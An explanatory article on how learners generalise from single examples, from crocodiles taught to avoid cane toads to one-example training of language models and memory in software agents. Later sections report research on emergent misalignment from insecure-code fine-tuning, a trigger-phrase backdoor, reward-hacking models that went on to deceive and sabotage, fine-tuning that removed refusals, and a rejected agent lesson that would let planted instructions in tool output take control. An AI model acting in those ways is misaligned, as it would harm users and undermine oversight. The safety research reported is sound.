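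Ward-Fear and colleagues made toad baits that caused nausea but didn't kill. They removed the head, internal organs and poison glands from each carcass and injected its back legs with lithium chloride. They put out 2,395 of these baits in gorges in north-western Australia, hanging them just above the water for five nights at a time. On the first and fifth nights, they hung a chicken neck beside each toad.

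In 2021, crocodiles took 92% of the toad baits on the first night and 51% on the fifth. At Scrooten, a single isolated pool with a high density of crocodiles, they took nearly all of both the toad and chicken baits on the first night, but 76% of the chicken and only 26% of the toads on the fifth. This difference suggests that they didn't take fewer toads only because they were full or had become afraid of the bait stations. Both baits hung from the same stand, so a crocodile that had learned to avoid the place or the equipment should have avoided both.

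The cameras couldn't identify individual crocodiles, so the researchers couldn't tell how many learned after one bait. Bait-taking fell more slowly where crocodiles could move in from other parts of the river, probably because newcomers were still eating their first baits. When the researchers returned to one gorge system a year later, crocodiles again took many toads at first, but stopped sooner than the year before. Some may have partly forgotten the lesson and needed a reminder.

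Lithium chloride is salty, so the crocodiles might have learned to avoid salty toads rather than toads in general. An untreated toad beside the other two baits would have tested this, but Ward-Fear and colleagues didn't include one. They think the salt is unlikely to have mattered, because these crocodiles swallow small prey quickly and sometimes live in brackish water.

Fewer crocodiles died, which is the best evidence that the lesson extended to live toads. The clearest comparison is between Danggu, a gorge with baits in 2021, and Roundwater, an unbaited group of pools five kilometres downstream. The percentages are shares of the estimated local population.

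| Year | Deaths at Danggu | Deaths at Roundwater |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 60 (33%) | No figure |
| 2020 | 63 (30%) | 6 (20%) |
| 2021 | 12, of which 3 came after baiting | 8 (40%) |
| 2022 | 21 (11%) | 8 (36%) |

Ward-Fear and colleagues report a 95% fall in deaths, comparing the 1.5% of crocodiles that died after the baiting in 2021 with the 30% that died in all of 2020. This exaggerates the effect, because it compares part of a season with a whole one. Only nine crocodiles had died in 2021 by the time the baiting ended, so deaths may already have been falling. The first full season after baiting was 2022, when the death rate was about two-thirds lower than in 2020.

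That would still be a large benefit, and deaths at Roundwater stayed high. But Roundwater was the only unbaited site and had only about 20 crocodiles. The researchers chose not to leave more sites unbaited because they expected many crocodiles there to die.

At the other baited sites, rangers and researchers found eight dead crocodiles before or during the 2021 baiting and none afterwards. Necropsies showed that wild toads, not the baits, had killed them. In the gorge system with two years of baiting, the researchers counted about 130 crocodiles each year. This suggests the population there held steady as the toads arrived, although there was no unbaited comparison.

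### When predators refuse harmless prey too

A predator that has been ill after eating a toad might also refuse native frogs. The crocodile trial can't show whether this happens, because chicken necks don't look or taste much like toads. The crocodiles took somewhat less chicken by the fifth night, but they may have been less hungry or still ill.

Ward-Fear and colleagues cite laboratory studies and small field trials in which other Australian predators learned to avoid toads, including monitor lizards, skinks and two kinds of carnivorous marsupial (quolls and the mouse-sized planigales). Learning to avoid toads doesn't by itself show whether these predators also avoid frogs. To find out, an experimenter would have to offer a frog after the toad, along with unrelated food to check that the animal was still hungry. The equivalent test for a fish would use toad tadpoles and native tadpoles.

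Experiments with other prey show that predators can learn to avoid one kind of animal while still eating a similar one. In a 1976 study that Jones describes, Samuel Linhart and colleagues tied a black rabbit in one corner of an enclosure and a white rabbit in another. Four coyotes could kill and eat the white rabbit, but got a shock if they went after the black one. Three of them learned to avoid black rabbits after three to five shocks, and left them alone for months. These coyotes could always compare the black rabbit with a safe one, whereas a predator that has met only a toad has no such comparison. The hawks described earlier refused both black and white mice after a single illness, unless the black mouse had also tasted different.

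Whether refusing frogs is a mistake depends on how dangerous and how common the toads are. Suppose a predator can't tell toads from frogs, and eating a toad would kill it, a loss equal to a thousand frog meals. It should refuse both if more than about one in a thousand of these animals is a toad. If the toads are small and only make it ill, a loss equal to ten frog meals, it should keep eating both until about one in 11 is a toad.

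Wide avoidance is therefore most useful when large toads first arrive, particularly for a predator with plenty of other food. It does more harm if the predator depends on frogs, or if most of the toads it meets are too small to kill it. A predator that never tries another frog also won't learn that frogs are safe. The frogs would benefit from looking like toads.

Young crocodiles are in great danger from toads, but they could also lose a lot by refusing frogs as well. The crocodiles that toads killed had a mean body length, excluding the tail, of 63 centimetres, compared with 82 centimetres for live ones. Ward-Fear and colleagues suggest that small crocodiles may meet more toads because they feed more at the river's edge, where they also catch frogs. Refusing both toads and frogs could save a young crocodile's life, but it would have to find other food.

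## Training experiments on neural networks

Several groups have trained neural networks on a single example, and what the networks learned often reached far beyond the example's subject.

### One problem and two million attempts

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, trained language models on one mathematics problem. In the problem, the pressure of the wind on a sail depends on the sail's area and the cube of the wind speed, and the solver must calculate the speed from the other figures. The correct answer is the cube root of 2,048, or about 12.7, but the answer key had 12.8.

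The researchers used *reinforcement learning*, in which the model writes its own answers and the training program makes the rewarded ones more likely. An answer earned a reward of 1 if its final number matched the answer key and 0 otherwise. Before training, the small model Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B solved 36.0% of MATH500, a test of 500 mathematics problems. Its best score rose to 74.0% after training on the sail problem alone, and to 75.2% after training on 1,209 problems.

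The gains varied a good deal between models. These are average percentages on six mathematics tests:

| Model | Before training | Sail problem only | 1,209 problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 17.6 | 35.0 | 35.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 22.4 | 40.2 | 42.8 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 2.0 | 15.0 | 22.0 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 17.5 | 19.0 | 19.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 37.4 | 44.3 | 49.1 |

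Training on one problem still involved many events. At each step, the program gave the model 128 copies of the problem and collected eight answers to each copy, for a total of 1,024 attempts. The model reached 74.0% after 1,860 steps, or about 1.9 million attempts at the same problem.

The method can't work without this repetition, because the program scores each answer relative to its group of eight. It subtracts the group's average reward from the answer's reward and divides by the standard deviation. With only one answer in the group, the reward would equal the average, and the model would learn nothing. If two of the eight are right, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each right answer scores +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. The program then makes every word of a right answer a little more likely and every word of a wrong answer a little less likely. This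 assigns credit crudely, because a right answer may contain useless or mistaken steps, but over many attempts the useful steps appear more often in right answers than in wrong ones.

The model also learns nothing from a group in which all eight answers are right. Before step 100 it was already solving the sail problem nearly every time, yet its average on the six tests rose by another 3.4 points by step 1,540. Wang and colleagues trace much of this later gain to a separate part of the training that favours less predictable wording. Without it, the model improved little after about step 150. They suspect that the model keeps trying new approaches, and that having to keep solving the sail problem eliminates the bad ones. By step 1,860 its answers to the sail problem mixed correct working with gibberish in several languages, but its answers to other problems still made sense.

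The topic of the training problem mattered surprisingly little. Training on one geometry problem raised the algebra score from 37.1% to 89.5%. Training on a number theory problem improved the number theory score less than training on a precalculus problem did (66.1% against 82.3%).

The effect can also reach beyond mathematics. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *One Sample to Rule Them All*, trained Qwen2.5-7B, a general model with seven billion weights, on one problem for 140 steps, with 2,048 attempts at each step. Their best problem, which other AI models wrote, was to calculate how many photons of violet light it takes to break all the hydrogen bonds in a short piece of DNA. They compared it with ordinary mathematics problems and a set of 1,389 problems that earlier researchers had picked for training.

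| What the model got | Mathematics | Physics | Chemistry | Biology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 20.4% | 4.4% | 4.4% | 5.1% |
| Training on the DNA problem | 38.3% | 20.6% | 15.7% | 54.2% |
| Training on one prealgebra problem | 38.0% | 17.4% | 12.2% | 51.7% |
| Training on 1,389 mathematics problems | 38.0% | 11.6% | 11.8% | 48.3% |
| The prealgebra problem in context, no training | 22.3% | 11.2% | 9.4% | 40.3% |

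The answer key for the DNA problem gives two photons. By the problem's figures, two photons supply about 598.5 kilojoules per mole, but breaking the bonds takes 600, so the answer should strictly be three. The model apparently improved at physics and chemistry while being rewarded for a slightly wrong answer, much as the other models did with the sail.

### Ability the model already had

The model probably already knew a good deal of biology, and the training changed how it answered, since a prealgebra problem is unlikely to have taught it biology. The last row of the table supports this. When Li and colleagues put the prealgebra problem in the model's context without changing its weights, its biology score rose from 5.1% to 40.3%. Some of the test questions came from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test with up to ten options, on which guessing gets about 10%. A score of 5.1% therefore suggests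 that the untrained model often failed to give a usable answer.

Wang and colleagues tested this explanation by rewarding any answer that the checking program could read, right or wrong. Training on the sail problem this way raised the small model's MATH500 score from 36.0% to 65.4% and its six-test average from 17.6% to 29.2%. In the comparable run, which rewarded only the right number, the scores reached 72.8% and 35.0%. So about two-thirds of the average gain could come from learning to finish with a readable answer.

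The untrained model's score hardly changed, at 35.8%, when a second language model looked for the correct answer anywhere in the response, so few of its errors were correct answers written in the wrong place. Often it never got to an answer. Given one equation to solve, it repeated the question and then wrote "Highlight" over and over.

The researchers then changed the answer key. With the correct value of 12.7, the model reached 73.4% on MATH500, about the same as with 12.8. With a key of 4, a wrong answer that the model learned to give, it reached 57.0%. With a large number that the model never guessed, and so was never rewarded for, it reached 64.4%. The model that learned to answer 4 therefore did worse than the one that was never rewarded, but it still finished far above its starting score of 36.0%. Trained for 20 steps with only the component that favours less predictable wording, the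 model reached 63.4%.

In *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (October 2026), Zhang, Lu and colleagues examined which words reinforcement learning changes. They studied Qwen3-4B after training on a large set of problems, so their results bear only indirectly on training with one. The training had raised the model's success on a single attempt from 10.0% to 19.3% on 120 problems from AIME, a hard American mathematics competition. The researchers let the untrained model write the answers and substituted the trained model's choice of next word or word fragment only where the two models' top choices differed. These substitutions, at about 4% of positions, recovered 90.5% of the gain.

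Simply making the untrained model begin with "Alright", the trained model's usual first word, recovered 35% of the gain. The trained model also often writes "Wait" before checking its work, but when the researchers inserted "Wait" into the untrained model's answers by a fixed rule, its success rate fell to 4.5%. The right word had to appear at the right point in the answer, and three-quarters of the useful substitutions were ordinary changes of wording that no simple rule would have picked out.

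The untrained model also caught up when given more attempts. With 256 tries at each problem, it solved 61.6% of them at least once, and the trained model solved 61.4%. Training had made good answers more frequent without enlarging the set of problems the model could solve. However, the mixture of the two models solved 67.5%, so the trained model's choices may be more useful than its own results at 256 tries suggest.

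This helps explain the one-problem results. The model probably learned something like "work steadily towards a clear answer", which is as useful for questions about biology as for questions about sails, and it could learn this from almost any problem that it sometimes got right. Better reasoning may account for some of the 5.8 points that readable answers don't explain. The gain would also plausibly depend on how much unused ability a model has, and Llama gained little from either one problem or 1,209.

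### A colour in the wrong places

Ordinary fine-tuning makes a given text more probable, word by word, rather than rewarding a model's own answers. In *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it*, Sun, Aksitov and colleagues (2025) studied what else changes when a model learns one new text this way.

Researchers had Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro write 1,320 short texts, which ranged from plain facts to randomly shuffled words. Each contained one of 12 keywords (three colours, three places, three jobs and three foods). One text described hurricanes as popular gathering places and ended by associating joy with the colour vermilion. After training on this text, a model began to use "vermilion" for sand, human skin and polluted water. It wrote that polluted water is often a muddy brown but can also be vermilion.

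Sun and colleagues call this *priming*, after the psychologists' term for how one event affects the response to a later one. To measure it, they took sentence openings on the same theme, such as "The color of the sand typically is". For each opening, they divided the keyword's probability after training by its probability before, then averaged the results. If "vermilion" went from one chance in 100,000 to one in 1,000, that opening would contribute a ratio of 100. A word with a large ratio can still be rare, but they confirmed that models with higher scores did write the keyword more often.

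The best predictor of priming was the probability the model gave the keyword, in its place in the new text, before training on that text. If the probability was below about 1 in 1,000, the trained model also used the keyword in other sentences, which it mostly didn't do with more probable keywords. The pattern held in the PaLM 2, Gemma and Llama model families. An engineer could measure this probability before training to spot troublesome texts.

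In the main experiments, each text appeared in 20 to 40 consecutive batches of training examples, but fewer appearances were enough. When Sun and colleagues put a text into only one batch in 20, the pattern was already clear after three appearances.

Learning about vermilion affected sentences about countries or jobs much less than sentences about colours. The link between surprise and priming was much weaker when the researchers put the texts in the model's context instead of training the model on them.

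A person who reads that joy is vermilion will probably conclude that the writer is odd and still think of sand as brown, as a latent-cause model would predict. The language models did almost the reverse, since the strangest texts had the largest effect on what the models wrote about sand.

One possible reason is that a surprising word needs a bigger change to the weights before the model will produce it. In PaLM 2, priming rose as the model memorised the text over the first five training steps. Priming didn't follow memorisation this way in Llama and Gemma, and Sun and colleagues say they still don't know the mechanism.

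They found two ways to reduce the effect. One is to rewrite the text so that the keyword is less surprising, by adding intermediate descriptions that lead up to it. For example, the hurricane text might first compare joy to a bright, warm red. On the 48 texts that had caused the most priming, this reduced priming by a median of 75% in PaLM 2 and about 50% in Gemma and Llama. This is better evidence than the original correlation that surprise causes priming, though rewriting changes the text in other ways too.

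The other remedy came from an unexpected result. Engineers who want to simplify an update usually keep the largest changes to the weights and drop the rest. Sun and colleagues instead dropped the largest 8% and kept the rest. In PaLM 2, priming fell by a median of 96%, while the model still learned the text and predicted ordinary Wikipedia text as well as before. The results were similar in Gemma and Llama. Nobody knows why this works, but it suggests that the memory of a text and its unwanted spread depend partly on different changes, so a learner could in principle keep the memory without the spread.

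### One refusal

Sometimes trainers want the effects of training to spread widely. Companies train their language models to refuse harmful requests, but later fine-tuning can undo that training. In earlier research, fine-tuning on ten harmful examples, for less than 20 cents, was enough to compromise one of OpenAI's GPT models. In *Safety at One Shot*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) asked how little it takes to repair the damage.

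They first fine-tuned several models on 100 harmful questions with helpful answers. Then they fine-tuned each damaged model ten times on a single example, in which a user asks how to bypass system security checks and the assistant briefly declines. The table gives the share of 330 harmful requests that each model failed to refuse.

| Model | Originally | After harmful training | After one refusal |
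|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.5% | 95.5% | 0.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 23.6% | 98.5% | 16.4% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 12.1% | 98.8% | 10.0% |

The repair worked about as well when the harmful training had included the same question about security checks, paired with advice to bribe the staff. It also worked on models that had lost some of their caution through fine-tuning on harmless tasks, such as writing database queries, and these models kept nearly all of their new skill.

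To explain this, the researchers examined the changes that training on a refusal would make to each layer of a network. They represented these changes as a grid of numbers and broke it down into simple patterns, ordered by strength. The 20 strongest patterns accounted for 86% to 95% of the total, depending on the model, although a layer of this size has room for thousands. The changes from a single general refusal also overlapped heavily with the average over all 256 refusals they collected, at 0.75 to 0.94 on a scale where 1 is complete overlap, and were nearly opposite to the changes from the harmful training. A refusal about one subject therefore pushes the network in almost the same direction as a refusal about any other.

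Some examples worked much better than others. The researchers had used a search procedure to select theirs from 256 candidates. They then tried alternatives on a damaged Llama 2 model that failed to refuse 95.2% of harmful requests. Each of three general refusals reduced this rate to 0.3% or less, while a refusal about malware reduced it only to 16.4% and one about financial advice to 15.2%. The researchers also repaired OpenAI's GPT-4.1, but with ten examples, the minimum the company's fine-tuning service accepts.

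All these models had learned to refuse before the harmful training began. The single example probably restored that earlier behaviour, and there is no reason to expect it to work on a model that never learned to refuse. It may also have made the models too cautious, since all three in the table ended up refusing more than they had originally. Their scores on tests of database queries, arithmetic and summarising barely changed, but a model that had started to refuse innocent questions about passwords could score just as well. Asking the models harmless questions that resemble harmful ones would test for this, just as one might offer a frog to a predator that avoids toads.

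### Going by heat or going by lids

The experiments so far measured how far a lesson spreads. Dasgupta and colleagues designed three sets of training examples to find out which feature a network picks, and whether it then follows a rule or goes by resemblance. In a stove version of their design, the learner would be tested on a cold lid after each set, and heat would be the feature that matters.

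| Design | What the learner has met | Is a cold lid safe? |
|---|---|---|
| Cue conflict | A hot lid that burns, a cold griddle that doesn't | Yes if it goes by heat, no if it goes by lids |
| Zero shot | A hot griddle that burns, a cold griddle that doesn't | Yes, by rule or by resemblance |
| Partial exposure | A hot griddle and a hot lid that burn, a cold griddle that doesn't | Yes by rule, unclear by resemblance |

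The cue-conflict design measures *feature bias*, as the green circle did. The other two designs together measure *exemplar bias*, which is how much the learner relies on resemblance. Adding a hot lid that burns shouldn't affect a learner that uses a simple rule, because heat still explains every outcome. But a learner that relies on resemblance now has conflicting evidence about a cold lid, which is cold like the safe griddle but a lid like the one that burned.

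The researchers tried this on a small network that sorted film reviews into positive and negative. In place of the lid, they used the word "film", which is about equally common in both. In the cue-conflict version, the word appeared in every training review of one kind and in none of the other. When reviews broke this pattern, the network classified them by their opinion only 19.7% of the time. Subtracting the 50% expected without bias gives a feature bias of −0.3, a strong preference for the irrelevant word.

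When no training review contained "film", the network correctly classified 84% of test reviews that did. When the training also included reviews with "film", but only ones with the opposite opinion from the test reviews, accuracy fell to 30.1%. The difference, 0.54 as a proportion, is the exemplar bias, which would be zero for a learner that followed a rule. The extra reviews were genuine and correctly labelled, and a network that judged only by opinion could have classified them all. They lowered accuracy because the network also used the word "film" to classify reviews.

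The same thing happened with photographs of faces. Networks trained to tell men from women classified 75% of blond men correctly if their training included no blond people, but only 60% if it included blond women. Twain's cat may have had the same trouble. If she already knew that hot griddles burn and cold ones don't, she learned nothing new about heat when the lid burned her, but she did learn to fear the lid.

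Researchers had already used the cue-conflict idea to look for the human preference for shape in neural networks. In *Cognitive Psychology for Deep Neural Networks*, Ritter, Barrett and colleagues (2017) tested Inception, then among the best networks for recognising photographs. They showed it an unnamed object and two named ones, one matching the unnamed object in shape and the other in colour. For example, a silver tuning fork might appear with a black tuning fork and a silver guitar clamp. The network gave the unnamed object the name of whichever object it represented as more similar.

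The network chose by shape in 68% of cases with photographs from a psychology laboratory and 97% with pictures from the web. But the preference varied widely between copies of the network that differed only in their random starting weights. These copies recognised photographs about equally well, so measuring accuracy alone would not have revealed that they would learn different things from the same new example. The test compared shape only with colour. In 2018 Robert Geirhos and colleagues reported that networks trained on the same large collection of photographs preferred texture to shape.

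Feinman and Lake (2018), in *Learning Inductive Biases with Simple Neural Networks*, showed that training can create a shape bias from very few examples. They gave a tiny network artificial objects, each with a shape, a colour and a texture, and named the objects by shape alone. Before training, the network matched completely new objects by shape 35% of the time, about chance level for three features. After training on three examples of each of four kinds of object, it did so 80% of the time. Networks that learned names based on colour acquired a colour bias instead, and needed fewer examples.

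Feinman and Lake modelled this on an experiment in which 17-month-old children played with objects from four such categories over seven weeks and developed a shape bias. The network also had plenty of practice, going through its dozen examples 200 times. A slightly larger network that worked from images needed six examples of each of eight categories to reach 75%.

They also noticed that a network can be biased before any training. When they drew the texture directly onto the coloured shapes, a network with random weights already favoured shape, so they had to supply texture separately to get a fair starting point. An engineer can therefore give a network an inductive bias just by choosing how to present the data.

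### One ambiguity, repeated thousands of times

For a large language model, the competing explanations of a training example may include what sort of assistant would write it. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for computer code, each paired with an answer that contained a security flaw and didn't mention it. On a selected set of questions unrelated to code, the fine-tuned model then gave hostile or harmful answers about 20% of the time, while the original model never did. The researchers called this *emergent misalignment*.

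This experiment uses thousands of examples rather than one, but each fits both "put flaws in code" and "harm the people you are helping". More examples of the same kind can't settle which is meant, just as drawing one marble from each of many bags can't show whether the marbles within a bag are alike.

Training on more examples can make a model generalise more broadly. When Betley and colleagues used 500 different examples of flawed code instead of 6,000, with the same amount of training, the model's behaviour changed less outside coding. Perhaps a model can learn a few hundred flawed programs as separate cases, but learns what they have in common when there are thousands.

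Context can limit how broadly a model generalizes from its training. In another version, the users said that they wanted insecure code for a class on computer security. The answers contained the same flaws, but the model didn't become hostile on other subjects, presumably because a helpful teacher would have written the same code. In a third version, the flaws appeared only when the request contained a particular trigger phrase. After training, the model misbehaved on other subjects too, but mostly when the phrase was present.

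Researchers at Anthropic reported a similar effect of context in November 2025. Models that learned to cheat on programming tasks during reinforcement learning also began to deceive and sabotage in other settings. When the researchers told the model in its training instructions that cheating was acceptable, it still cheated, but most of the other misbehaviour disappeared.

The broad lesson may be easy to learn because the model has already learned most of it. Its training data includes a great deal of text by and about unpleasant people, and it can imitate them. Earlier in 2025, OpenAI researchers had found a pattern of activity inside GPT-4o that was associated with morally dubious characters and became stronger after this kind of fine-tuning. Strengthening the pattern made the model misbehave, and weakening it made a misaligned model behave better. Fine-tuning a misaligned model on a few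 hundred harmless examples was enough to return it to normal.

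## Software agents that store lessons from one attempt

Software agents often learn from a failure by reading a record of it later, with no change to the model's weights. A program gives the model a task and a list of tools, such as functions for looking up a contact or adding an event to a calendar. The model writes a call to one of the tools, and the program runs it and adds the call and its result to the model's context. The model then writes its next call. When the task is over, the program can discard this transcript, keep it for later tasks or ask the model to write a lesson from it.

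In 2023, Noah Shinn and colleagues published Reflexion, an early system that wrote lessons. After a failed attempt, the model writes a critique of what it did, and the program adds the critique to the context for later attempts.

Such an agent faces much the same choice as the burned cat. If a call to the calendar tool fails because the date is in the wrong format, the agent could write "put the year first in calendar dates", "check every argument before calling any tool" or "avoid the calendar tool". All three fit the failure. The last lesson could persist for a long time through the hot stove effect, since the agent would stop using the calendar. But researchers can read an agent's lesson, see how broad it is and rewrite it, which they can't do with a cat's.

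### Repeating a call that has just failed

An agent usually still has the failed call and the error message in its context when it decides what to do next. Designers assume the model will read the error and try something else. In *Feedback That Backfires*, Gumaan (2026) tested this assumption on six small language models (135 million to 1.7 billion weights) and found that having the failed call and error message in context made all six more likely to repeat the call.

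Gumaan's measure, the *corrective gain*, is the model's log probability of writing the failed call before the failure is added to its context, minus its log probability of writing that call afterwards. If the probability drops from 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000, the gain is about +2.3. If it rises from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100, the gain is about −2.3, and the record has had the opposite effect to the one the designers wanted.

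The average gain was −17.4, which means the exact call became about 35 million times as probable. Such a large change is possible because any particular string of text is extremely improbable to begin with. The change is easier to interpret across four possible calls (the failed one, the correct one and two other wrong ones), where the failed call's share of the total probability rose from 0.06 to 0.54.

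Gumaan made these failed calls by altering correct ones, for instance by leaving out a required argument, so that every model faced the same failures rather than its own mistakes.

A model might repeat a failed call because it misunderstands the error or because it tends to copy text already in its context. To separate these explanations, Gumaan kept the call the same and changed the message after it. One version reported the failure, while the other said only that the program had recorded the call. Comparing the neutral version with no record of the call shows the effect of the call's text, and comparing the two versions shows the effect of reporting the failure.

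The call's text raised the logarithm of the probability by an average of 14.5, which was 83% of the total. The news of the failure raised it by another 2.8 instead of lowering it, probably partly because an error message often names the tool and the argument again. In a second set of tests, on repairing short Python programs, the error message pushed the models slightly away from the failed program, but their tendency to copy it was far stronger.

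Copying also made the correct call more likely, since the two calls usually share most of their text. But the correct call's log probability rose by only 4.3, so the failed call still became much more likely relative to the correct one.

If copying is the problem, a clearer error message shouldn't help much, while removing the call's text should. Gumaan tried several changes to the usual record:

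| Change to the record | Effect on the logarithm of the probability of repeating the call |
|---|---|
| A longer error message with a hint | −0.20 |
| An instruction not to repeat failed calls | +0.07 |
| An error message that quotes the failed call | +0.71 |
| The same failure recorded three times | +4.03 |
| A description of the failure instead of the call | −13.22 |

The first two effects are small enough to be due to chance. The instruction leaves the failed call in the context, where the model can still copy it. The description removes the call but keeps the reason it failed, such as a badly formatted argument. A bare note that the first attempt had failed worked at least as well as the description, so the benefit came from removing the call rather than from explaining the error.

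Gumaan then let one model, with half a billion weights, choose its own calls in 24 tasks.

| What the agent had after a failed call | Tasks solved | Failed calls that repeated an earlier failure |
|---|---|---|
| The call and the error message | 42% | 31% |
| The same, with an instruction not to repeat it | 58% | 24% |
| A description of the failure | 33% | 16% |
| No record of the failure | 33% | 80% |
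| The call and the error message, with exact repeats blocked | 42% | 8% |

Deleting the record of the failure led to the most repeats because it put the model back in exactly the situation that had produced the mistake. The model always chose its most probable continuation, so it made the same choice again. Blocking exact repeats didn't necessarily make the model try a different approach. In one task, it kept the faulty call and added pieces of the error message to it.

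Fewer repeated calls did not mean more solved tasks. The model often wrote a sentence when it should have written a call, and changing the record of a failure doesn't correct that. Telling it not to repeat calls raised the number of solved tasks from 10 to 14, although the instruction's effect on repetition could be chance. Gumaan offers no firm explanation.

All of these results come from small models. Larger models in the same family copied less, and Gumaan did not test the largest ones. A line fitted to the six models suggests that the effect would disappear at about 38 billion weights, but the estimate ranges from 20 to 79 billion depending on which model is left out. Gumaan also cites indirect evidence from a harder setting, a 2026 analysis by Zhanfu Yang of attempts to fix real software bugs. It estimated that errors were about seven times as frequent when an earlier failed attempt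 was still in the context, but it doesn't show that the agents were copying their earlier actions.

### Written lessons that reach too far

Turning the failure into a written lesson removes the failed call's exact text, but the agent then has to decide when the lesson applies. Tang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Agents Remember?*, had an agent write a lesson after each task and compared its performance with and without that lesson. They used four groups of cases. One of their lessons said that whenever a request mentions "reschedule", the agent should edit the existing calendar event rather than create a new one. For a lesson like this, the groups might contain:

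- **Source replay:** the original request, or a slightly altered version.
- **Near transfer:** requests to move other events.
- **Superficially similar cases:** a request that mentions rescheduling one meeting but asks for a second one.
- **Previously solved tasks:** unrelated jobs that the agent could already do.

Many lessons helped on closely related tasks but hurt performance on tasks that were only superficially similar. Broad lessons that didn't clearly state when they applied did more harm than specific ones, both on these superficially similar tasks and on tasks the agent had previously solved. The harm grew as the agent stored more lessons, even when it kept only those that had improved its performance on the original task. When the researchers rewrote some of the harmful lessons with narrower conditions, much of the benefit remained.

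Tang and colleagues then built a test that a lesson must pass before the agent stores it. The agent first states when the lesson applies, what to do differently, what should happen as a result and how a program can check it. It then tries the lesson temporarily on eight cases where it should help, 16 chosen to expose overgeneralisation and 16 tasks the agent already solves. The lesson must raise the average score on the first group by at least three percentage points and lower the average score on the third by no more than one point. It can fail in no more than 5% of the second group, so a single failure in the 16 cases blocks it.

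The "reschedule" lesson improved the score on the first group by 10.4 points but failed three of the 16 cases meant to expose overgeneralisation. The agent then narrowed it to explicit requests to change an event's time when exactly one event matches. The narrower version improved the score by only 7.6 points but failed none of the 16 cases, so the agent stored it. A lesson to follow urgent instructions in a tool's output also helped with some tasks, but it would have let anyone who could plant such an instruction take control of the agent. It failed five of the 16 cases, and no simple condition separated its good uses from its bad ones, so the agent rejected it.

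In one run, the agent stored 104 of 380 proposed lessons. Another 101 helped enough on similar tasks but failed the other tests. An agent that tested lessons only on similar tasks would have stored those too.

The test improved performance as well as safety. On AppWorld, a set of everyday tasks in simulated apps, the agent completed 78.8% of tasks, compared with 68.2% for the best other method using the same language model. About 3.6% of its stored lessons later damaged performance on other tasks, compared with 7.9% for the other method. This share rose to 10.6% without the cases meant to expose overgeneralisation, and to 9.4% when a language model judged the results instead of a program.

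A lesson that fails in one in ten such situations still has about a 19% chance of passing all 16 cases. The method also needs tasks whose results a program can check, and a person or program has to think of the misleading cases. A cat burned by a hot lid could safely test her lesson on a cold lid, but an agent whose mistakes are expensive or irreversible needs a simulation or a safe copy of its tools.

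### What happens when lessons are rewritten

An agent can store a sound lesson and later make it worse by editing it. Many agents regularly merge new lessons with old ones to keep their notes short. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, chose 19 visual puzzles that OpenAI's GPT-5.4 could solve without any notes. They gave it the correct solutions one at a time and had it update its notes after each. By the tenth round, the model solved only 52.6% of the same puzzles with its notes in context. When it wrote the notes from all the solutions at once, it still solved every puzzle.

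The solutions were correct in both cases, so they can't explain the decline. In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues changed how the model was allowed to update its notes:

| What the model could do | Accuracy after 400 steps |
|---|---|
| Add lessons and edit old ones | 43.2% |
| Add lessons with the old ones in view | 50.0% |
| Add and delete lessons, but not edit them | 64.0% |
| Add lessons without seeing the old ones | 70.0% |
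| Keep the original records and write no lessons | 76.6% |

Editing the lessons caused much of their loss in usefulness, and letting the agent see old lessons while it wrote new ones caused more. But even lessons written without either were less useful than the records they were based on.

Zhang and colleagues found that models often combined lessons from different kinds of puzzle and left out the conditions under which a lesson applied. In simulated household tasks, lessons from one task increasingly misled the agent on a similar task, which differed in whether the agent had to clean an object before putting it away. In a simulated shop, a stored routine led the agent to keep clicking through pages of results instead of buying something. Deleting that routine raised the agent's success rate.

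Stronger models also declined when they managed their own notes. Claude Sonnet 5 solved 40% of puzzles without notes and reached 58% with them, then fell to 48% by step 400, which was still better than having no notes. GPT-5.5 went from 78% to 80% and then to 68%, which was worse than having no notes.

Deleting a bad lesson may not remove its effects. Suppose an agent has stored the lesson "avoid the calendar tool" and arranges meetings by message instead, so that its records contain many meetings arranged this way. If it later deletes the lesson and searches those records for useful patterns, it may learn from them to keep arranging meetings by message. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, call this *error reproduction*.

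They propose keeping the records but not the lessons. For each new task, the agent finds relevant records and, if past experience suggests it would help, writes temporary guidance from them. It discards the guidance when the task is over. Wang and colleagues tested several kinds of memory with three language models on three sets of tasks. These are the averages over the nine combinations:

| What the agent kept | Success on new tasks |
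|---|---|
| Nothing | 40.6% |
| Lessons | 49.0% |
| Records and lessons | 49.3% |
| Records | 53.5% |
| Records, with temporary guidance when useful | 59.9% |

Stored lessons were better than no memory on average, but the agent did worse with both the lessons and the records than with the records alone. In a more direct comparison, agents wrote the same kind of guidance and either stored or discarded it. Agents that discarded it did better in all four settings. The largest difference was for Llama-4-Scout on household tasks, where it succeeded 54.7% of the time when it discarded the guidance and 26.7% when it stored it.

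That comparison shows that storing the guidance did harm, but the harm could have come from the agent following old guidance directly rather than rediscovering its errors. The evidence that errors are reproduced is a correlation between earlier and later lessons. Temporary guidance doesn't entirely prevent the problem either, because it affects what the agent does and therefore what goes into its records.

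### Checking a lesson against its source

An agent could instead keep both the lesson and the record of the attempt, and check the record when the lesson is in doubt. Lee, Choi and colleagues (2026) built such a system, WikiTrace, which they describe in *Don't Just Trust Your Memory*. WikiTrace links each lesson to a summary of the attempt it came from and to the full record.

The researchers started from a credit assignment problem. An agent may take dozens of actions and then learn only that it succeeded or failed, so whoever writes the lesson has to guess which actions mattered. They collected 355 cases in which an agent using memory failed a task that it had solved in all three attempts without memory. A language model compared the attempts and traced 52% of the failures to a stored item that the agent had followed. In 70 cases the item was wrong, and in 41 it was valid but didn't apply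 to the task. In most of the others, the agent misunderstood a valid item or overlooked a better one.

Under one stored rule, a task involving a lamp was complete once an object was next to the lit lamp. The record of the attempt that produced the rule contradicted it, but an agent that had only the rule couldn't know that.

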